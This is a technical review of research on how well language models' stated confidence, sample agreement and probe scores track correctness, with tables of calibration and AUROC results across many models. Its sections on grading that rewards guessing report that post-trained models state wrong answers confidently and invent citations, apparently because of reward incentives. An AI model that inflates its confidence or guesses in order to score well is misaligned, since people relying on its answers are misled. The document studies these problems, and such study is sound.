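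Confidence thresholds chosen on one subject also failed to limit errors on another. For five models, Shen took thresholds that kept errors under 20% on ARC, which tests school science, and applied them to TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. All five exceeded 20% on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5 14B and by about 30 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

### When accuracy overtakes confidence

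Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, surveyed eleven larger or more capable models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The paper mainly compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary chat models. It also includes Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, so size can be compared within one family.

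| Question set | Accuracy, 8B and 70B | Average confidence, 8B and 70B | ECE, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true or false) | 69.3% and 78.6% | 86.0% and 90.6% | 0.17 and 0.12 |
| SciQ (science) | 91.1% and 95.4% | 94.5% and 94.7% | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| LSAT logic problems | 33.7% and 38.4% | 88.8% and 89.5% | 0.57 and 0.52 |
| SAT reading | 83.8% and 91.9% | 85.5% and 85.8% | 0.12 and 0.10 |
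| LifeEval (age at death) | 48.4% and 53.5% | 59.9% and 72.0% | 0.14 and 0.19 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 52.1% for both | 71.2% and 63.7% | 0.20 and 0.14 |

The 70B model had the lower ECE on five of the six sets. On science, logic and reading, it was four to eight points more accurate, but the two models' average confidence differed by less than a point, a pattern also seen in the small models.

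Only the HaluEval results could show a real change in judgement. Both models rated answers supplied to them, about half of them invented, so the share of correct answers was the same for each model. The 70B model was less confident on average and better calibrated. This doesn't show that it was better at telling the invented answers from the true ones, since a model can lower its ECE by lowering all its ratings, and the paper gives no AUROC.

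On SAT reading, the 8B Llama model was slightly overconfident, and the 70B model was underconfident by about six points. OpenAI's o3 was even more underconfident, with 97.7% accuracy, 75.6% confidence and an ECE of 0.22, nearly twice that of the 8B model. If accuracy keeps rising while confidence stays the same, calibration improves until the two are equal and then gets worse.

People also show this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to measure it using questions that vary in difficulty but not in subject. They gave models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked for the age at death and the probability that this guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. The models stated an average probability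 of 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the changes in difficulty much better. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Some may have recalled values from the life tables. A model that screened the written reasoning found strong evidence of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 50.1% of o3's. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of only 0.04 with almost no sign of it. Reasoning didn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence, but 52.1% of its answers were right.

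### Twelve models on factual questions

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) conclude that stated confidence generally becomes more reliable with both model size and accuracy. They tested twelve models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). The models gave an answer and a probability between 0 and 1. The claim about size is based on a chart of the models with known parameter counts, and the researchers note substantial variation around the trend. They also group models loosely by size, placing the 70B Llama 3.3 in a tier labelled 10B to 20B.

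They designed a new measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, around a user who accepts an answer only if its stated confidence s reaches a threshold t. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses t ÷ (1 − t) points if it is wrong. A rejected answer earns nothing. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

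A wrong answer loses about 0.19 points at a stated confidence of 0.5 and 3.6 points at 0.99. If an answer given with confidence s has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). The slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − s), which is zero when s = p, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected score.

On SimpleQA, every model had a negative score and an ECE between 0.49 and 0.84. The table shows results for seven of the models and includes two columns calculated here from the published figures. Accuracy plus ECE equals a model's average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. If confidence were unrelated to correctness,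 AURC would equal the overall error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | Error rate | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 0.705 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 0.642 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
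| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.585 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Within the GPT-4o and Mistral families, the stronger models had lower ECE and AURC, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Average confidence was around 0.9 for all of these models. Their AURC was at most 0.06 below their error rate, so accepting the most confident answers first was little better than accepting answers at random. Confidence was more informative in GPT-oss-120b, although that model answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o.

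On MedQA, Mistral Large was less accurate than Mistral Medium (75.3% against 84.8%) and had a worse ECE (0.111 against 0.064), so calibration followed accuracy rather than size. The confidence scores ranked answers much better on MedQA than on SimpleQA. GPT-4o mini had an error rate of 0.20 and an AURC of 0.10 on MedQA.

The prompt used to elicit confidence affected the Behavioral Alignment Score more than the choice of model did. When the prompt requested three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, GPT-4o mini's score on SimpleQA rose from −3.86 to −0.42, above GPT-4o's −1.30 with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy and AURC barely changed, so the new prompt mainly lowered inflated confidence values.

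Recalibration had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues fitted a rising step function on 1,000 labelled questions, which cut GPT-4o mini's ECE from 0.886 to 0.036 and raised its score to 0.001. A model that always states zero confidence would score 0, so the recalibrated confidence was no longer misleading but contained hardly any useful information.

### Whether the number responds to the answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found only a mild and uneven improvement with model size on three new measures of confidence scores. They compared ten kinds of score on eleven models, with published sizes from 7B to 123B, using four sets of short factual questions. Robustness is how little a score changes when the prompt is reworded, and stability is how little it changes when the answer is reworded. Sensitivity is how much more the score changes when the answer's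 meaning changes. For stated confidence, larger models generally did better on robustness and stability, but the trend for sensitivity was inconsistent. They also plotted ECE, Brier score and AUROC against size, and saw weaker improvements than earlier studies reported.

Sensitivity matters because a score can have a good AUROC and ECE without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty and a score equal to each question's chance of a correct answer. This score was the same whether the answer was right or wrong, yet it had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. It would help a user decide which questions to look up, but not choose between two birthplaces that the model had produced for the same person.

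Stated confidence was close to this extreme. The table shows averages over the models for stated confidence and P(True).

| Question set | Stated confidence: AUROC | Stated confidence: sensitivity | P(True): AUROC | P(True): sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| PopQA | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

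P(True) ranked answers better than stated confidence did on all four sets, and it changed more when the answer changed. Stated confidence scored high on robustness and stability, but so would a model that gives 95% for every answer, so those scores are only weak evidence in favor of stated confidence.

High sensitivity isn't enough either, since the measure doesn't depend on which answer is right. For example, when asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70B Llama model showed perfect sensitivity by giving a confidence of 1.00 to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0.00 to the right one, "concave".

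*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a small study of newer models, found an even weaker connection between confidence and correctness. Six models read three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Confidence varied more with the model than with whether the match was right. Average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while each model's own ratings varied much less, with standard deviations of 5 to 13 points. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for the other three, down to −0.27 for GPT-4o.

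The models' average confidence didn't follow their ability either. When they saw the texts without any background, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 got 23% right with an average confidence of 88%.

This task is very narrow. It has three texts on one topic in one language, and Lee used them because the youngest writer gave the most formal answer. A model that associates formal writing with adults will make the same confident mistake every time, so negative correlations are not surprising. Hundreds of repetitions make the result for these three texts more certain but add no new texts. Guessing a writer's age is also very different from recalling a fact, and the study has no human results to show how hard the task is. The study gives a reason to distrust comparisons of confidence between models, but it can't be used to estimate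 how well these models rate factual claims.

### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute with reasoning models, because each sample includes a long chain of thought. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples improve uncertainty estimates. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities.

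For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among the samples. The agreement score was the share of samples that gave this answer, which differs slightly from the usual count because it includes the answer itself. The stated confidence was the average confidence stated in those samples. A third score was the plain average of the other two. The table gives the AUROC for whole answers, averaged over the models and tasks.

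| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence outperformed agreement on average at every number of samples tested. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most pairs of right and wrong answers tie. The gap narrows as more samples allow finer distinctions. With eight samples, agreement outperformed stated confidence on four tasks, by a tiny margin in physics and engineering and a clear one in law (0.668 against 0.594) and on AIME problems (0.900 against 0.817). The AIME result comes from only 60 questions.

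In all three subject areas, combining the two scores with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. The exact weighting made little difference. Combining agreement and stated confidence also worked better than using either one alone for single claims in long answers. Combining the scores helped most when there were few samples, which is also when the two scores ranked answers least alike.

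Long reasoning seems to weaken one sign of correctness in particular, the agreement between a model's answers. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared results at equal numbers of tokens. At high effort, agreement was much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, while stated confidence still separated them well. This may be because the model already tries several solutions and discards most of them during a long chain of thought, so its final answers vary less.

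The three models differ in design and training, so the study can't isolate the effect of size, although the 8B model had the highest average AUROC in mathematics on all three scores. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, and the researchers didn't measure calibration. The results support asking a reasoning model for its confidence twice and checking whether the answers match, at least for questions with one short answer.

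### Declining to answer

All of these surveys required the models to answer and to state their confidence in the answer. A model can also express doubt by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. The published rates vary widely between leading models, so highly capable models evidently behave very differently when they don't know an answer.

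These rates measure willingness to answer. They don't include a score for each claim, so they can't be used to calculate an AUROC or a calibration error. A model that always answers has a rate of 100%, even if it gives every wrong answer 5% confidence and every right one 95%. A model that declines nearly every question has a very low rate, but its confidence may still be a very poor guide to which of its few answers are right.

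The rate also does not give the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. Suppose one model fails to answer 10% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 60% of those. Another fails on 50% and gives a wrong answer on 12% of those. Both models answer 6% of all questions incorrectly, but the first leaves 4% unanswered and the second leaves 44%.

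## Theory of when agreement between samples matches accuracy

The measurements so far don't explain why agreement between samples should match accuracy. Developers don't train a base model to vary its answers when it is likely to be wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that ordinary training on text can produce this behaviour as a by-product.

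They ask a model each question 50 times at temperature 1 and group answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, the same agreement score Del and colleagues used. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answers are right as often as this confidence implies.

### Why answer frequencies can match accuracy

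Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real text. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is:

average loss = −0.6 × ln(confidence) − 0.4 × ln(1 − confidence)

This loss is 0.696 at a confidence of 0.7 and lowest at 0.6, where it is 0.673. The model could therefore lower its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less probable on these questions. Training should already have made such a simple improvement, so a well-trained base model should not show the gap.

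The argument by Nakkiran and colleagues has three steps. They fully prove the first, that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Second, they assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Third, they argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before generating its first token, how its own samples will divide among the possible answers. The model generates one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability towards or away from "Paris" before the wording of its answer is fixed. It only has to predict its own likely answers, not which one is correct. For the second and third steps, they prove only weaker statements.

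The researchers tested the final step by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B, on grade-school maths problems. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. When an add-on did this well, the original model was also well calibrated. The poor results came from models that reasoned step by step, and from the 0.5B model when it answered in full sentences.

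### What breaks the match

The argument applies to models trained to predict text, but chat models usually get further training with a different goal. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and pushes the model towards the preferred one in each pair. As the theory predicts, the first two were better calibrated than the third, because fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining. The third was clearly miscalibrated. Across six pairs of base and chat models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's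 turns from the model's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

With step-by-step reasoning, agreement between samples also fails to match accuracy, even in base models, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned through the problem. This can make the model underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many individual samples were wrong, so semantic confidence was well below accuracy.

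The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Lowering the loss makes a model match what people write, so if most texts on a subject repeat a myth, most of the model's samples will repeat it too. A related theory of hallucination has the same limit. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this theory counts anything in the training text's source documents as a fact, whether or not it is true.

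Sampling settings also affect agreement without changing what the model has learned. If a model splits 70 to 30 between two answers at temperature 1, and the first token determines which it gives, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises agreement by shifting the split to 84 to 16.

A chat model's biographies therefore fall outside the theory. The theory could in principle cover a base model's biographies, since they can be grouped by anything, including the birthplace each one gives. The model would then have to be able to predict, before it starts writing, which birthplaces it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only questions with a single answer.

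### The test of size

The theory does not depend on model size. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers seldom publish the amount of training data and computation.

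Base models that answered directly showed no link between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Earlier work, including by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but this improvement did not appear for sampled answers.

Most of the overconfident models were chat models. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so the more accurate ones had a lower maximum error. Beyond this limit, the researchers saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration. Underconfident models became better calibrated only as they approached perfect accuracy, and it is unclear whether that pattern is robust.

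These results concern calibration alone. Nothing in the theory says how well a model's frequencies separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How the checker changes the score

Even if the frequencies match the facts, an agreement score may not, because a checker has to decide whether each sample supports the claim. Let q be the share of samples that contain the claim, s the checker's rate of recognising support that is there, and e its rate of seeing support that is absent. Then:

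expected agreement score = q × s + (1 − q) × e

If an invented false claim appears in 20% of samples, a good checker with s = 0.95 and e = 0.05 gives it an expected score of 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. A weak checker with s = 0.9 and e = 0.4 gives it 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50, and most of that score comes from samples that never mention the claim. A perfect checker would also give 0.50 to a claim that appears in half the samples, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

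The weak checker also narrows the range of expected scores to 0.4–0.9, compared with 0.05–0.95 for the good checker. Suppose a true claim appears in 80% of samples and a false one in 20%. The good checker scores the true claim 0.54 higher on average, and the weak checker scores it only 0.30 higher. If each claim is compared with nine other samples and the checker's mistakes are independent, the AUROC for distinguishing the two claims is 0.99 with the good checker and 0.91 with the weak one. More samples would bring the weak checker's AUROC closer to 1 but would not correct its calibration.

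If e differs between claims, the checker's mistakes can affect how the claims are ranked. A checker that draws on its own knowledge, as the larger Llama 2 model may have done, can wrongly see support more often for statements it would judge true anyway. Suppose a true claim and a false one each appear in 20% of samples, and the checker has an e of 0.4 for the true claim and 0.05 for the false one. With s at 0.95, the scores are 0.51 and 0.23. The checker makes more mistakes on the true claim, but they help rank it above the false one. If the checker instead tends to judge plausible false claims true, its mistakes make the ranking worse.

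When a false claim appears in every sample, q is 1 and the expected score is s, which is 0.95 for the good checker and 0.90 for the weak one.

### One hundred questions, two models

Agreement between samples can also seem a better or worse indicator of errors in a larger model, depending on the statistic used. Suppose a small and a large model each answer the same 100 questions several times, and we record only whether the answers to each question are unanimous.

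| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 |
| Right and unanimous | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 75% | 87.5% |
| Share of wrong answers that are unanimous | 20% | 50% |
| AUROC of unanimity | 0.70 | 0.69 |

When all samples agree, the large model's accuracy is 12.5 percentage points higher than the small model's. But unanimity is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones in the large model, and AUROC is nearly the same for both models. The small model's samples are unanimous for 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. For the large model, the figures are 87.5% and 50%.

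Suppose the user looks up every answer that is not unanimous. With the small model, the user makes 60 searches and finds 40 errors. With the large one, the user makes 20 searches and finds 10. The user misses 10 errors in both cases. The large model saves the user 40 searches, but its wrong answers are more than twice as likely to be unanimous. Either model could be said to track accuracy better, depending on the measure, so a claim about the effect of size means little without a stated measure.

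### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of why chat models state errors with confidence. Part of the account concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out if it did not see them in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound holds for any learning method, so it applies to larger models too.

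Agreement scores should catch many errors of this type. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages models from saying that they don't know, which later training ought to teach them to do. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so models keep guessing.

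Vempala (2025), a co-author, argued in a talk of the same name that treating "I don't know" like an error also destroys calibration. A small example suggests how this could affect agreement. Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three possible answers. Drawing answers in proportion to these probabilities scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.40. Using right-or-wrong grading as a training reward therefore favours a model whose samples all agree, even though their answer is right only 40% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but such a reward pushes towards the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed.

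Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error, the same penalty as in the Behavioral Alignment Score. At t = 0.75, for instance, the deduction is 3 points. A guess with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with the simplest kind of agreement check. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

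| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of all four models, whatever the penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

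The ranking of two smaller models also changed. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini therefore ranked higher, despite making almost four times as many errors. With instructions to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini.

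On this account, a model's size does not determine whether it avoids false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid them, and notes that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Models may not respond properly to a stated penalty. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often as the threshold rose, but they remained overconfident. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so declining every question would have scored higher. By contrast, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for errors, and its models declined at nearly the same rate throughout, according to the review of earlier work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Applying the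 threshold to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results, so the confidence contained information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer.

The same review reports that models in *I-CALM* (2026) responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. A test-taker that maximises its score would respond the same way to a suitable reward as to a suitable penalty, so the models may have been reacting to the wording more than weighing the odds. In one attempt the review describes, putting the threshold into the prompt during reinforcement learning did not solve the problem either, so changing the grading may be necessary but not sufficient.

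Whether the reward causes the errors is also unsettled. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with later training stages of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models.

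This fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and it was not. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may supply sources simply because they were asked to. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

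Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, must always continue the text, can't withhold an answer and can't represent its own uncertainty. In their view, only an outside system that checks claims and blocks unsupported ones can eliminate false statements. They support this with an experiment in which such a system prevented every false answer.

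That experiment shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from better incentives. A model can also continue a text with "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions under ordinary instructions. Base models are calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their probabilities contain no information about whether their answers are correct.

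Ackermann and Emanuilov have better support for their claim that a model does not check its answer against the world as it writes. If a model has learned a wrong date with high confidence, a penalty for errors gives it no incentive to decline to answer.

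## Experiments on wrong facts that get high scores

A wrong fact can get a high score because the model repeats it in every sample, or for other reasons, such as the model having written the answer itself. Experiments since 2025 mostly don't show that small models are more prone to these problems, although we might expect this because the 7B Llama 2 model gave high scores to some false claims. The clearest exception is common misconceptions, where small chat models do worse.

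### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same mistake. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then compared the answers in pairs. The mistake counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

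The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 chat models with 3B to 72B parameters and four Llama 3 chat models with 1B to 70B on science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's mistakes.

Mistakes in the tests could explain part of this pattern. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer all 16 times will be marked wrong, and this will happen more often with better models. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic grader disagreed with a human on only 1 of 300 answers, but that check can't reveal wrong reference answers if the human relied on them too. The low temperature also makes unanimous answers more common than they would be at a temperature of 1.0.

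Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect the two kinds of error. One method was semantic entropy, which groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the probability of each group

The entropy is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. High entropy counts as a sign of error.

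Another method, the hidden-state probe, is a small neural network trained to use the model's internal activations at an answer's last token to predict whether the answer is right. It requires labelled examples and access to those activations, so users of most commercial models can't apply it.

The researchers tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. For each model they built two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones, and added correct answers to both. The table shows this report's averages of the published AUROCs for the four models on both question sets.

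| Method | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.86 | 0.94 |

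The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how the researchers chose the errors. A self-consistent error has zero or near-zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and ranks below it whenever the right answer's own samples vary. If 80% of the right answers were unanimous, for instance, AUROC would be about 0.40. The same reasoning applies to any score that depends only on agreement between samples.

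The drop for P(True) and the probes is more informative, because neither depends on whether the samples agree. P(True) still did better than guessing, so it can add information to an agreement score. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was lower for Qwen2.5 14B than for the 7B model (0.53 versus 0.62 on SciQ, and 0.71 versus 0.75 on TriviaQA). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results are not evidence that P(True) is worse at detecting a smaller model's self-consistent errors.

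### Checking with a second model

Different models often repeat different mistakes. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this difference in their cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe, trained on its activations, rates the answer. The final error score is a weighted average:

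combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model's probe + λ × score from the second model's probe

The researchers chose λ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, using the second model raised average AUROC by about 0.06 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and by about 0.08 when the question sets differed. The second model processes the answer only once, which takes much less compute than drawing more samples.

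The gain seems to have two sources, which Tan and colleagues' test of different second models helps to separate. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B alone scored slightly lower, at 0.813, but combining the two gave 0.845, so the second probe must have detected errors that the first missed. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, AUROC reached 0.869 and the best λ was 1, meaning that the 7B model's activations added nothing and the gain came entirely from using a more knowledgeable model.

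The 9.6% figure makes models' errors look more independent than they are, presumably because Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times as large as Qwen2.5 14B, answered many of the questions correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a public collection of multiple-choice results from 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second public collection, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

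More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A second model may therefore be a less independent check on a strong model than on a weak one. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so several models can choose the same plausible wrong option even if they would have made different mistakes in free-form answers.

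### How reasoning makes errors more alike

Reasoning, as well as size, affects how often a model repeats a mistake. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without a long chain of reasoning, keeping the parameters the same. The 8B and 32B models answered each question eight times, on three sets of maths problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

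The main measure was the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same question are identical. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers to a question, three of them "12" and two "15". There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, of which 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 match, so the chance is 0.4.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13, so a model's wrong answers were more alike. It also made the models more accurate, so they got a smaller and different set of questions wrong. When Althoubi kept only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

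Using a larger model did not have the same effect. Without reasoning, the 32B model's wrong answers matched less often than the 8B model's on all five tests, by 0.01 to 0.08. With reasoning, they matched less often on three tests and more often on two. The two models got different questions wrong, so small differences are weak evidence about the effect of size. Althoubi's measure also counts partial agreement, while Tan and colleagues counted only errors repeated in every sample.

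Reasoning can reverse the relation between a score and accuracy. In the 8B model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was a sign that the answer was right when the model didn't use reasoning, but a sign that it was wrong when the model did. A threshold chosen in one mode could therefore favor wrong answers in the other.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. At a given level of medical knowledge, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency didn't predict which concepts it would get wrong. The result may help people choose between models, but it doesn't help them identify a doubtful claim.

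### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, one wrong fact can make the next one look plausible, as when Llama 3.3 invented an architect's career for a racing-car designer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6B model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8B model.

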